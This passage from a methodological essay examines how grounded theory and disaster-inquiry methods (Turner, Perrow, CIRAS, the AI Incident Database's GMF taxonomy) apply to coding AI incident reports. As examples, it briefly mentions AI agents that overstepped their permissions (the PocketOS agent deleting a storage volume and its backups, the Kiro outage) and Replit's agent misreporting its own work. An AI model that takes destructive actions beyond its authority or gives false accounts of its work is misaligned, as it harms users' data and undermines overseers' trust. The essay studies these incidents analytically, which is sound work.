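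The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a version that is easy to prove. Every possible selection from four incidents, say PocketOS, OpenClaw, Operator and Alexa, counts as a property that the selected incidents have and the others lack. For example, PocketOS and OpenClaw share the property "destroys data", while Operator and Alexa share "nobody is watching". Each incident is either in a selection or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties, including one that no incident has.

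PocketOS and OpenClaw share every property that selects both. With those two fixed, only Operator and Alexa can still be in or out, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 properties. PocketOS and Alexa also share four, because OpenClaw and Operator are then the two that can vary. The same reasoning works for every pair. With n incidents, fixing two leaves n − 2 free choices:

properties shared by any pair = 2ⁿ⁻², out of 2ⁿ

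Each pair therefore shares a quarter of all properties, whether there are four incidents or 695. In the four-incident example, each pair shares four properties, and each incident in the pair has four more that the other lacks. If similarity means the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two incidents has, it is 4/12, or one third, for every pair.

Most of these properties seem silly, but whether a grouping looks contrived depends partly on what the analyst wants to know. PocketOS and Alexa share the property "involves either a car rental database or a loudspeaker", which OpenClaw and Operator lack, but no sensible coder would use it. They also share a more reasonable property that the other two lack, which is that outsiders dealt with the aftermath. Railway helped to recover the PocketOS data, and the police turned off the music in the Alexa case. Someone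 studying emergency response might want this category.

Starting with a short list of features doesn't solve the problem either. The pattern-recognition site 37steps considers objects described by k yes-or-no features, which allow 2ᵏ combinations and 2 raised to the power 2ᵏ logical functions. Two features, such as "destroys data" and "nobody is watching", give four combinations and 16 functions, including "destroys data or nobody is watching, but not both". If all 16 count equally, any two incidents that differ in at least one feature again share exactly four. A coder who counts only the original two has already decided that they matter more than the other 14. 37steps concludes that someone with a good understanding of the subject has to choose the features.

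### What the theorem leaves open

The absurd result depends on two assumptions: that every possible selection counts as a property, and that all properties count equally. Blumson examines attempts to drop the first by admitting only some properties as real, and finds that several fail. For example, if only the most specific descriptions count, no two different things share any property, so everything is equally dissimilar. He prefers to drop the second assumption and give properties different weights.

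Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, whereas Goodman thought the weights reflect what people find important. If Lewis was right, some groupings of incidents are better than others regardless of who does the coding, and careful comparison might find them. But his examples of natural properties, such as charge and mass, come from physics, and Blumson points out that everyday objects do not usually resemble one another in those respects. An incident category such as "holds more authority than the task needs" is even further from physics than the ways everyday objects resemble one another.

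Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) connects his theorem with another of Goodman's puzzles, about the invented colour "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Categories that fit all past incidents equally well can likewise lead to different expectations about a new system.

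The theorem rules out pure emergence, in which comparison yields categories without any view of which features matter. It still allows some weightings to be better than others, and it allows coders to choose or revise a weighting as they read. A coder might give excess authority more weight after seeing that it often accompanies serious losses. The coder would have learned this from the reports, but must already have decided that serious losses matter. Glaser could accept this, since his rule about the main concern is itself a way of weighting features. But analysts who follow that rule still bring weights to the reports, which they take from the method.

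### Where the weighting could come from

Glaser and Strauss's own answer was theoretical sensitivity, in which a trained analyst supplies the weights. Glaser and Holton require someone who can tolerate confusion, keep an analytic distance and think about many variables at once, but who arrives with as few fixed ideas about the setting as possible. The distinction between knowing how to build theories and already having one about the case is reasonable, since a sociologist in the 1960s could have known plenty about building theories and very little about dying patients.

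It is less obvious what training coders of AI incidents should have. A security engineer who reads about PocketOS will probably notice what the agent's token allowed it to do, while a sociologist may notice that nobody asked the company before the deletion. Both observations are correct and useful. Sensitivity helps explain how coders find categories, but it also gives coders with different training a reason to find different ones.

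Charmaz accepts this consequence, since on her constructivist view another researcher might well construct different categories. By the early 1990s, Bryant writes, many researchers regarded grounded theory as naively inductive, and the constructivists responded by abandoning or reinterpreting "emergence" and "discovery". Charmaz prefers to speak of "theorizing", a practice of interpretation, and is reluctant to promise a finished theory. This view allows an insurer and a safety engineer to group the same incidents differently. But it gives no reason to prefer one grouping over the other, and anyone deciding which safeguards to buy needs such a reason.

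Constructivism has attracted criticism from two directions. In *Where are the Grounds for Grounded Theory?*, James draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy to argue that constructivists' analytic practices still depend on the idea of fixed essences, which constructivists claim to have given up. Albrecht (2019), who takes a constructivist approach herself, worries about giving up too much because, she argues, if nothing emerges from data, there is nothing to conceptualize. Her point seems right for incident reports. A coder was able to construct the label "misreports its own work" only because Replit's agent had made false statements, and could not have constructed it from the log of Haberstroh's speaker.

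A third answer uses the form of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. In induction, a researcher sees the same result in a number of cases and infers that it holds for all cases of that kind. Abduction begins with a surprise. Kelle quotes Peirce's description, which has three steps:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
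3. There is therefore reason to suspect that A is true.

The researcher needs prior knowledge both to form the expectations that make C surprising and to supply the parts of A. For Peirce, the new element is the combination of those parts. One of Kelle's examples is Max Weber, who explained the economic success of Protestant merchants by their religious beliefs, although the two seemed to have little connection.

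In 2012 the sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Iddo Tavory developed this into a research method, abductive analysis, in which researchers revise theories they already hold when they find surprising cases. They recommend starting with broad theoretical knowledge, which is the opposite of Glaser's advice about reading.

The revision after the Kiro outage fits this pattern. The outage was surprising only to an analyst who expected a safeguard outside the agent to hold, and the agent's inherited permissions explained why it happened. An analyst without that expectation might have recorded it as another service failure.

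Abduction produces candidate explanations, and several may account for the same fact. Amazon's explanation, user error, also makes the outage unsurprising. Kelle therefore insists on testing any such explanation further, and a single report is rarely enough to do that.

### "Theory", "ground" and "discovery"

Thomas and James (2006), in *Reinventing grounded theory*, think the method cannot be repaired, and they reject Charmaz's version along with the older ones. They object to three words in the title of Glaser and Strauss's book.

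They argue that "theory" can mean a hunch about a pattern, such as a gardener's theory about why the geraniums are dying, or an explanation that has survived serious attempts to refute it. In their view, grounded theorists produce hunches but claim the authority of tested explanations. They give the example of *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that doctors noticed in patients with stomach ulcers. The bacterium might have caused the ulcers, or existing ulcers might have weakened patients and let it in, and researchers had to do much more work to find out which. Only such work, and not coding alone, provides what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called an "inference ticket", a licence to reason from one thing to the other.

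Thomas and James object to the word "ground" because, they argue, researchers cannot remove their own assumptions, so the data offer no base free of interpretation. "Discovery" suggests that the theory was already there to find. They would call the process "invention", because an invention is one construction among many possible ones.

Nelson read this critique as a doctoral student and nearly gave up grounded theory. He eventually kept it for three reasons: no method is perfect, so it is sensible to use an imperfect one critically; grounded theory is a craft with useful techniques; and researchers can examine their own influence on the results as they go. He accepts much of the criticism of the three words and, like Charmaz, talks of theorizing, so he keeps the techniques but largely gives up the claims Glaser made for them.

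People who study AI failures lose little by giving up "ground" and "discovery", since an engineer can use a good category without believing that it was already in the data. Giving up "theory" is a greater loss, because they want to know where the next failure will occur. But the ulcer example also supports grounded theory, because someone had to notice the bacterium before anyone could test whether it caused ulcers. The claim that agents act without consent when only an instruction restrains them is at that early stage. Engineers can test it by giving an agent the same task many times, with and without an enforced limit on its permissions, whereas Glaser and Strauss could not have run a comparable experiment on dying patients.

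Thomas and James also complain that coding breaks up people's accounts and pushes their voices aside. This matters less when the purpose is to prevent outages than when it is to understand why a child struggles at school. Keeping the full accounts alongside the codes is still useful in practice. An analyst with only the codes could not have gone back to the passage about Fowler's saved credit cards after reading about Kiro.

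### A weaker sense of emergence

These objections still allow a more modest claim, that a category can be said to emerge if reports led the coder to make it after the existing categories had failed. The coder's interests affect when a category counts as having failed, but the reports can still surprise the coder and make a new category necessary. For example, comparing PocketOS with OpenClaw led to splitting "could not stop it" into two codes.

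Unlike Glaser's version, this claim can be tested. Before reading, coders would write down their categories and describe, for each one, a report that would not fit it. While coding, they could choose "none of these", and they would record every change to the list along with the report that prompted it. Kelle recommends actively searching for such misfits, both cases that contradict a category and events that no category covers. If the list is the same after several hundred reports, the coders brought their categories with them rather than finding them in the reports, though the categories may still be good ones.

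A list of categories can also hold up because its categories are too vague to fail. The MIT label "Lack of capability or robustness" would fit almost any malfunction, so we learn little when it fits a new incident. "Acting without consent" could become as vague, since its definition has already been widened once to include Kiro. One change may be an improvement, but if the analyst widens the definition after every misfit, the category will eventually exclude nothing. To guard against this, the analyst can record after each change which incidents the new definition still excludes.

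Surprise depends on expectations, so this test will not lead everyone to the same list. An insurer interested only in lost data might never notice that PocketOS and OpenClaw differ. The evidence would be stronger if teams that started with different categories read the same reports and independently made the same split. Cohen's kappa cannot provide this evidence because it assumes that coders share a codebook. The same comparison would be useful for AI studies that start from a borrowed framework and for language models whose prompts contain example categories, because readers need to know which of those categories the reports changed.

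## How a theory of one setting becomes general, with evidence from accident inquiries

A category drawn from incident reports may describe only the systems in those reports. Glaser and Strauss treated extending a theory from one setting to many as separate research, and their own work on dying shows how much that involves.

### From dying patients to status passage

The first book from the hospital study, *Awareness of Dying* (1965), is about who knows that a patient is dying. In some cases only the staff know. In others the patient suspects it, or both sides know and pretend otherwise, or everyone talks about it openly. Glaser and Strauss asked what leads to each situation and what follows from it. For example, patients who don't know cannot settle their affairs, and nurses have to watch what they say around them. Andrews and Nathaniel reviewed the literature in 2009 and confirmed that this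 substantive theory was still useful in practice, according to the introduction to a reprinted chapter by Glaser and Strauss on how to apply it. That is good evidence about the care of dying patients, but little evidence about other settings.

Work towards a formal theory began with an article, also from 1965, that treated dying as a "status passage", a person's movement from one recognised social position to another, as when a student graduates or an apprentice becomes a qualified worker. Most passages sociologists had studied followed a timetable with prescribed steps, but dying has no timetable, so hospital staff have to keep judging how far along a patient is, and someone needs the authority to announce it.

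In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*, Glaser and Strauss mention that they could generalize their theory of dying by deleting the word "dying" and writing about unscheduled status passages, but all the data would still come from hospitals. They preferred to compare many kinds of passage, and did so in *Status Passage* (1971), using other researchers' studies as well as their own. They compared properties such as whether people want the passage, whether anyone can reverse it and who controls its timing.

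Julius Roth's research on tuberculosis hospitals in the early 1960s provides such a comparison. Like dying patients, Roth's patients did not know when their passage would end, but they wanted it to end so they could go home. They noted how long other patients had waited and bargained with doctors for an earlier date. In both settings, uncertain timing leads people to look for signs of progress, but whether they try to speed up the passage depends on whether they want the outcome. A study of dying patients alone could hardly separate these two conditions, because death in hospital is usually both unscheduled and unwanted.

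AI incidents raise the same difficulty. In a sample of only coding agents, broad permissions will often come with fast, destructive commands, and an analyst can't easily tell which matters more. Operator also had broad permissions, including access to saved credit cards, but it took minutes to make its purchase. Adding shopping agents to the sample therefore improves the theory more than adding another fifty coding agents would.

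### What a grounded theory can claim

Researchers mean different things when they say that a finding generalises. Statistical generalisation goes from a sample to a population. If 10% of 695 randomly chosen incidents involved excessive permissions, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 695) = 0.022

or about two percentage points. The formula assumes that chance alone decided which incidents entered the sample. Incident databases contain what somebody noticed and submitted, and theoretical sampling departs from randomness on purpose. A grounded theory therefore can't support a claim that 10% of all AI failures involve excessive permissions, however many reports the analyst has read.

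Robert Yin, whose *Case Study Research* first appeared in 1984, argued that case studies support analytic generalisation, which goes from cases to a theory. He compared a case to an experiment. Chemists check whether an experiment's result recurs, and whether it stops occurring when the theory predicts that it should, rather than asking what population the experiment represents. Yin called these checks literal and theoretical replication. For the hypothesis from the Kiro outage, literal replication would mean finding another agent with overly wide credentials and a similar failure. Theoretical replication would mean finding a similar agent whose narrow credentials blocked the action. The second case is much harder to find in an incident database, because people don't report outages that were prevented.

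Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed transferability instead, in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). They thought that researchers could not know every setting where their findings might be used, so the person using a finding has to judge whether the two settings are similar enough. The researcher's duty is to describe the original setting in enough detail for that judgment. A bank that reads about PocketOS would need to know what the agent's token allowed, where the backups were and whether the cloud provider delayed deletions.

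An analyst can claim analytic generalisation for a grounded theory if the theory states the conditions under which something happens and the analyst has checked those conditions in contrasting cases. The theory can also be transferable if readers get enough detail to judge whether it applies to their own setting. A list of failure modes without conditions can only be transferable, and it loses even that if readers get the labels without the reports.

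An example from the British railways shows why the conditions matter. *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management* (Ross and Plunkett, 2004) describes a train company whose drivers had passed 169 signals at danger in five years. One type of train, the Class 156, had a high share of these incidents even after the analysts allowed for mileage. Driver history, season and the gradient of the line did not explain it. The company then held focus groups, where drivers who heard that the 156 had a problem couldn't say what it was, and some praised its brakes.

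Eventually some drivers mentioned that the 156 ran on the more monotonous routes, where they found it harder to pay attention. This fitted the company's records, in which incidents with the 156 were more likely to involve starting against a red signal than sliding past one. That pattern suggests distraction rather than a braking problem, so the company did not need to change the trains. It also learned that its defensive driving course did not address this kind of incident, because the course dealt mainly with overshooting.

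"Class 156 trains pass more red signals" was true of this company and well supported by its data, but it would have misled another company that ran the same trains on busy lines. "Drivers on monotonous routes start against red signals" is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it includes the condition under which drivers made the error. It still came from one company, and Ross and Plunkett did not yet have results from the changes that followed. Anyone who sorts AI failures by model or product risks the same mistake, since those labels may stand in for the kind of work people give each product.

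### Coverage against detail

The more cases a category covers, the less we can learn from it about each. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori described this trade-off in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). Colleagues were applying terms such as "participation" and "mobilization", which they had developed for Western democracies, to countries all over the world. Sartori distinguished a concept's extension, the cases it covers, from its intension, the attributes a case must have. Adding a required attribute can reduce the number of cases or leave it unchanged, but never increase it, because every case with attributes A, B and C also has A and B.

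An analyst who wants a concept to cover more cases should therefore openly drop an attribute from its definition. Sartori called this climbing the ladder of abstraction. He objected to "conceptual stretching", in which researchers apply a term to new cases but leave its meaning so vague that nobody notices the poor fit.

The PocketOS deletion can serve as an example at three heights on the ladder.

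| Level | Description | Other cases covered | Remedy suggested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | A coding agent used a token meant for managing internet domains to delete a storage volume, along with its backups. | Companies with the same kind of token and backup arrangement | Restrict the token; store backups somewhere else. |
| Middle | A system had more authority than its task needed, and no separate check stopped it from using that authority. | Kiro, Operator | Issue narrow permissions for each task; put approval steps outside the system. |
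| High | An organisation relied on a precaution whose assumptions no longer held. | Kiro, and many accidents without any AI | Review precautions whenever different people or machines take over the work. |

An engineer could act on the first row immediately, but it would not help a company that uses agents to send email. The last row is very broad, since an investigator could probably find an outdated assumption in any organisation that has had an accident. Its remedy, "review precautions", also doesn't specify which precautions. The middle row seems the most useful for comparing AI systems, because it still excludes some incidents, such as a mistake that an agent with narrow permissions makes within its own task, and a designer can see from it what to change.

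The trade-off between a definition's length and its coverage holds when requirements are joined by "and", but not when they are joined by "or". David Collier and James Mahon examined this complication in 1993 for concepts whose cases share only some of their features. After the Kiro case, the hypothesis about acting without consent came to require either that the barrier was only an instruction or that the system's credentials allowed the action. The definition became longer and also covered more cases. An analyst can keep adding alternatives to fit awkward cases until the definition excludes nothing, so it helps to check whether the alternatives have something in common. These two do, since in both, nothing independent of the system blocked it.

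### Barry Turner's disaster inquiries

The closest precedent for grounded-theory coding of AI incident reports is from the 1970s, when Barry Turner, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, used grounded theory on official reports of British disasters. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three of them. In 1966, a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses at Aberfan in Wales, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. In 1968, an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, killing 11 people. In 1973, a fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, killed 50.

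Although a landslide, a train crash and a fire have little in common as engineering failures, Turner found shared features when he looked at what people in the organisations had known. One was rigid belief about where danger lay. The coal industry concentrated on underground hazards and gave little attention to its tips. Organisations also disregarded complaints from outsiders, as the National Coal Board did when local people raised concerns about the tip above the school. Turner called another feature a "decoy", a visible problem that distracts people from a worse one. At Hixon, the transporter's crew worried about touching the overhead electric wires and crossed at about two miles an hour, but the crossing gave only 24 seconds' warning of a train.

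His other features included difficulties in passing on information, failure to follow regulations, a tendency to play down emerging danger, and "strangers", meaning untrained people on the site, such as the lorry drivers at Hixon and the holidaymakers at Summerland.

For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner extended the analysis to 84 inquiry reports from an eleven-year period. He did open coding with pen and paper. In a 1994 recollection quoted in *Analysing Interviews*, he describes writing each concept at the top of a file card with a reference to its source paragraph, then adding references as he found more instances. He ended up with 182 cards, which he "sifted, sorted and juggled" into a model. He wrote general definitions for recurring categories and looked for causal links between them.

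The model has six stages, listed here with Hixon as the example.

| Stage | What happens | At Hixon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal starting point | People share beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. | Officials accept automatic crossings as safe, provided that drivers of slow loads telephone the signalman first. |
| Incubation | Events at odds with those beliefs build up, and people miss or misread them. | The haulage company reports an earlier near miss at another crossing and gets a dismissive reply. The crew and its police escort don't know about the telephone rule. |
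| Precipitating event | Something happens that exposes the gap in the defences. | The transporter starts to cross without a call. |
| Onset | The direct consequences follow. | The train hits the transporter. |
| Rescue and salvage | People improvise and make quick first adjustments. | Emergency services free the passengers. |
| Cultural readjustment | An inquiry reports, and beliefs and precautions change. | A public inquiry leads to new requirements for automatic crossings. |

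Turner was mainly interested in incubation, a stage that could last for years. He thought so much goes wrong during this stage that "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant". This view is hard to apply when coding AI incidents, because the reports about Replit and PocketOS describe the agent's last action in detail but contain far less about the months in which people set up its access.

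Turner already had some ideas when he read the accident reports. "Intelligence failure", a phrase in his 1976 abstract, came from earlier work on organisations, and he had read Herbert Simon on how decision-makers manage with limited information. These ideas led him to look for what people knew and when. The idea of the decoy seems to have come from the reports, so it emerged in the weaker sense.

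The result counts as a formal theory because it comes from comparing mines, railways and leisure centres, but its data came from one country and one kind of document.

### How the model fared

Later researchers applied the model to accidents that Turner had not studied. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, connect it with the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Bhopal gas leak. The University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* describes similar organisational precursors in the loss of the shuttle Columbia, an accident at the Texas City refinery and a walkway collapse at the port of Ramsgate. The psychologist James Reason took a compatible view of accidents in high-risk technologies, arguing that front-line operators rarely start a breakdown and mostly supply the local trigger for weaknesses that managers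 created earlier.

Some of this work changed the theory as well as confirming it. Turner's outsiders at Aberfan had been residents and councillors. Tombs (1990) used Turner's ideas to study the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and argued that managers had treated their own workers as an outside group, with no legitimate say in safety. The category of outsiders could then include people within the organisation, because its defining feature became that nobody with authority had to listen to them. The revised category covers more cases and describes the mechanism more clearly, which is what Glaser and Strauss hoped to gain from a new setting.

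Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger launch decision, agreed with Turner that how information spreads through an organisation is important. As quoted in the 2023 review *Barry Turner*, she added reasons why it spread as it did at NASA, including competition, the agency's structure and its regulators. Turner's categories hardly cover these wider influences. *In the Footsteps of Turner* (Le Coze, 2021) lists the neglect of such large-scale structures among the weaknesses that Turner himself had begun to see in grounded theory, along with the uncertain link between theory and data. Kelle had a similar worry about axial coding.

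These successes are weaker evidence than they look. An investigator who knows the model will search the years before a disaster for missed warnings, and most organisations have some. Turner's definitions also exclude some possible counterexamples. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of slides on the book's second edition, gives his definition of a disaster, which includes the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate. He classes an event as an accident if its only cause was that someone saw a clear warning and responded badly. The model therefore rules out some events partly by definition, because an event without incubation would not be the kind of disaster it describes.

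Charles Perrow, the American sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), raised a more basic objection. Accident investigations, he pointed out, examine only systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Suppose that organisations ignored warnings before 95% of disasters. What this tells us depends on a number that no inquiry collects, the share of safe organisations that also ignore warnings:

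strength of evidence = share among disasters / share among safe organisations

If 10% of safe organisations ignore warnings, the ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, and ignored warnings are a useful sign of danger. If 90% do, the ratio is about 1.06 and they are nearly useless as a sign. Reading another 84 inquiries would not help to show which percentage is right. Turner's features may well be causes, and his account of how each one led to harm gives some reason to think so, but he could not use them to predict which organisation would have the next accident.

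Perrow worked in the opposite direction, starting with what he called a "primitive theory" about complexity and coupling. When he received transcripts about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he "pounded them with it". Within thirty days he had a paper that extended the theory to tankers, aircraft and chemical plants. He argued that small failures interact in ways nobody expected, and that in a tightly coupled system the damage spreads before anyone has time to intervene. He seems to have known little or nothing of Turner's work at the time.

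The last section suggested that categories deserve more trust if analysts who start from different ideas arrive at them independently. Turner and Perrow come fairly close to such a test. They found the same general pattern, but their explanations of it depended a good deal on the analyst. Both concluded that large accidents grow out of several small failures and that blaming the last person involved misses the point. Turner emphasised shared beliefs and the handling of information, whereas Perrow emphasised the structure of the technology and, later, power. Perrow saw "not so much in common" between them in spirit, describing Turner's strength as culture and his own concern as structure. In the second edition of *Man-Made Disasters*, Turner and his co-author Nick Pidgeon complained that Perrow's concepts of complexity and coupling were hard to use in analysis and probably not independent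 of each other.

### Coding short reports in large numbers

Turner had long documents and could work alone. Organisations that collect thousands of short reports need several coders, and they worry mainly about whether the coders agree.

CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System, is one such collection. The University of Strathclyde set it up for the British railways so that staff could report safety concerns without their employers learning who they were. Confidentiality made the reports hard to verify. Wallace, Ross and Davies (2003) explain in *The Application of the Hermeneutic Process to Qualitative Safety Data* that the usual accuracy checks did not apply, so they relied on showing that different interpreters could agree on what a report meant.

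Ross and Plunkett describe how CIRAS staff telephoned each person who had sent in a report, recorded the interview and transcribed it in full. Coders then applied a taxonomy to the whole transcript, using software that recorded their decisions from first thoughts to final codes. They repeatedly tested how well they agreed and discussed unresolved cases until agreement was satisfactory. Each report became a row of ones and zeros showing which codes applied.

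The Strathclyde group had learned not to trust coding just because it looked stable. In *The Creation of a New Minor Event Coding Scheme*, Wallace, Ross and Davies (2002) tested a system that another high-risk British industry was already using for minor events. The system produced replicable data, but its causal codes failed the normal statistical criteria in a reliability trial, so they decided to build a new set. Ross and Plunkett cite other data on root causes in which two patterns of coding correlated at 0.837, although the coders agreed on only 42% of individual cases.

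This can happen because totals hide disagreements. Suppose two people code four reports as either "fatigue" or "training". One codes the first two reports as fatigue and the others as training, and the second coder does the reverse. Both count two cases of each, but they disagree about every report. A safety manager who looked only at annual totals would not notice. The disagreement does more damage to theory building, because a claim that fatigue leads to a certain kind of error depends on both the fatigue code and the error code being on the right reports. Ross, Wallace and Davies (2004), in *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, hold that a coding scheme is only as useful as the consensus people can reach when applying it.

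The CIRAS coders' agreement, like a high kappa, shows that their codes were usable, but not that railway staff's accounts required those codes, especially since the coders had started from a taxonomy.

Once the codes were reliable, the team could count them. It used 551 reports over 40 weeks to estimate how many reports about fatigue to expect in a normal week, then set a warning line that a normal week would have at most a 5% chance of crossing. On a chart covering 64 weeks from June 2000, only the week beginning 9 April 2001 crossed the line. That week was in the run-up to Easter and about two weeks after the clocks changed, which had also altered shift patterns. Ross and Plunkett present the warning as a reason to investigate. It is weak evidence that Easter shifts tire people out, because at a rate of 5%, chance alone could produce about three warnings in 64 weeks (64 × 0.05 = 3.2).

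CIRAS reports that train crew were its largest group of reporters in 2025/26 and that rules and procedures had become its most common theme, often because local practice had departed from the official rules. In one case, staff were dispatching the same trains in several different ways. Turner had found unnoticed departures from the rules in his inquiries half a century earlier. The railway reports are useful here because most concern situations that have not led to a disaster.

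Health care has much larger collections of incident reports. England and Wales set up the National Reporting and Learning System after a major investment in 2003, and health organisations send it reports from their local systems. *A cross-sectional mixed methods study protocol to generate learning from patient safety incidents*, by Andrew Carson-Stevens and colleagues, describes a planned study of the reports from general practice. They planned it partly because they did not expect a theory of one setting to work in another, even within one health service. Most research on patient safety came from hospitals, and they thought its lessons had limited use in general practice, which sees different patients and organises care differently.

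Carson-Stevens and colleagues published the results in 2016, after coding 13,699 reports. For each report, coders recorded what had gone wrong, what had contributed to it and how it had affected the patient. The team counted the combinations and then read selected groups of reports more closely for themes. These included poor communication when patients moved between general practice and hospital, and failures to recognise that a patient was getting worse. The team described their conclusions as hypotheses that needed further development and testing, which is a fair description of what coding short reports can provide.

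A related study, *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care*, separates counting incidents from explaining them more clearly. Two reviewers independently selected reports from the same system, covering nine years and 2,191 incidents. About 30% of the incidents had harmed the child, and 12 children had died. The researchers used all the reports to find the most frequent and most harmful types of incident. To understand why the incidents happened, they studied a smaller sample of reports, chosen because they included information about causes, and discussed the results with people from several disciplines.

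### An inquiry and a short report compared

The inquiry into Aberfan sat for 76 days and heard 136 witnesses. Its members could compare what residents had written with what officials remembered, and could ask why nobody had acted on a letter. Turner could code incubation only because the inquiry had gathered this kind of evidence. Someone who fills in a form after a prescribing error knows what happened at one desk on one day, but may not know why the hospital's letter arrived late. Coding ten thousand such forms will show how often letters arrive late, but the forms may not contain the reason.

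An inquiry report is detailed, but its writers have already decided what the accident was about. Turner noticed that inquiries turn a confused, ill-structured problem into a well-structured one that the culture can absorb. A coder who works from the finished report inherits that structure and may mistake the commission's theory for a pattern in the events. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a letter that looks like an obvious warning afterwards may have been one of hundreds at the time. For this reason, Turner cautioned against judging the decision-makers too harshly.

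Governments hold inquiries into catastrophes, whereas short reports by railway staff and doctors also cover near misses and minor errors, so an analyst can use them to compare harmless events with serious ones. If ignored warnings turn up as often in reports of harmless events as in reports of serious ones, the analyst has grounds to doubt that they explain the serious ones. This comparison only partly answers Perrow's objection, because people still don't report uneventful weeks.

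CIRAS partly combined the two by telephoning the people who had written in. A researcher with a few inquiries and many short reports could similarly develop a hypothesis about causes from the inquiries, then check in the short reports whether the same conditions occur where there was little or no harm. For AI incidents, developing the hypothesis is harder than checking it, because most available accounts are brief and are often written by journalists who had no power to question the company involved.

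## What AI incident reports record and what they omit

Most AI incidents reach a public database because a journalist has already written about them. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain that the database's editors work from press reports, allegations in lawsuits and other public disclosures. Someone submits an article, and an editor decides whether the event counts as an incident and whether the database already has it. A new incident gets its own number, and later articles about it go under the same number. By 2024, 96 named people had submitted about 3,300 reports from about 1,200 websites, so what a small group happens to read affects what the database contains.

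The AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, covers only a sudden event that "becomes public", so it excludes failures that companies keep to themselves.

Coders read incident accounts that a witness, a journalist and an editor have each shortened. For example, the AIID's summary of the Operator purchase left out Fowler's permission to add eggs.

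### Deciding what counts as one incident

Grounded theorists compare incidents with one another, but in these databases an editor has already decided where one incident ends and the next begins. Sometimes no boundary is obviously right. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against many families. It is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions, and the harm has no clear end, because families faced severe financial burdens and many children went into foster care. The AIID records the scandal as one incident, although an editor could have made an entry for each family.

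Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem. The AIID has a separate entry for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, because that one fake received enough reporting, while other entries cover whole campaigns. Paeth and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to journalists, who merge events into a larger story and drop the details an editor would need to separate them.

Grouping car crashes into one entry can hide differences in cause. One AIID entry covers a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. If the entry has no details that distinguish those crashes, a coder cannot compare them with each other, as Glaser's rule requires. They may have had quite different causes. Other entries describe a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

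The AIID's editors proposed a category for recurring failures called "variants", meaning incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. Some such category seems necessary, since a chatbot with millions of users may make the same mistake with thousands of them. But before filing a report as a variant, an editor has to judge that the cause is the same, which is often what a coder wants to find out.

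Some entries have no identifiable victim. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. The AIID lists this as an incident because of the danger to society, although it is unclear whether the system harmed any individual viewer. A coder who builds categories from what happened to a particular person will have trouble classifying it.

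### Goals, methods and causes

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) examines how much technical explanation incident reports can support. Its Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy labels each incident with the system's goal, the method used to build it, and the technical cause of the failure. Coders nearly always know the goal, such as translation or face recognition, and can often find out the method, such as a transformer neural network. Outsiders seldom know the technical cause, such as bias in the training data, so experts have to infer it.

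The two researchers developed their labels from batches of incidents, without a fixed list, which resembles open coding. An annotator handles a new incident in five steps:

1. Label the system's goal from the text of the reports.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and note which methods their labels name.
3. Infer the likely method from the reports, those earlier incidents and technical knowledge.
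4. Add earlier incidents that involved the same method.
5. Infer the likely causes of failure from everything gathered so far.

For each label, the annotator marks the supporting passage and can add a comment explaining the reasoning. The annotator also classifies the label as "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only probable.

In the first 41 incidents, annotators applied an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes per incident, and 51% of all labels were only "potential". Causes received the most labels even though the reports contained the least information about them. Annotators who were unsure of the cause may have listed several candidates. Anyone who counts the labels without checking which are "potential" will overestimate how much the database contains about causes.

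More recent figures are on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, which shows the most frequent labels in each layer. The "potential" goals listed there have one incident each, as we would expect if goals are nearly always known. It is more puzzling that "generalization failure", a cause which roughly means that a system coped badly with conditions unlike those it was trained for, is "known" in 68 incidents and "potential" in only 24. The five most frequent known causes have 232 uses in total, and the five most frequent potential causes have 110. Some of the known causes, such as "lack of transparency", are visible from outside. For the rest, "known" probably reflects how sure an annotator felt, since a news story rarely contains enough evidence to establish the cause.

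Looking up earlier incidents can also spread errors. Suppose one annotator guesses that a translation system used a transformer. The next annotator looks up translation incidents, finds the label and repeats it. After ten incidents, the database seems to show that translation failures involve transformers, even though the only basis is one guess. Grounded theorists also return to earlier cases, but they do it to revise a category, whereas GMF annotators do it to fill in facts missing from a report. An analyst can limit such errors by setting aside every "potential" label and checking the others against the marked passages.

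GMF has little to offer where nothing failed technically. A deepfake that fools its audience has worked as its maker intended.

### Details that seldom appear

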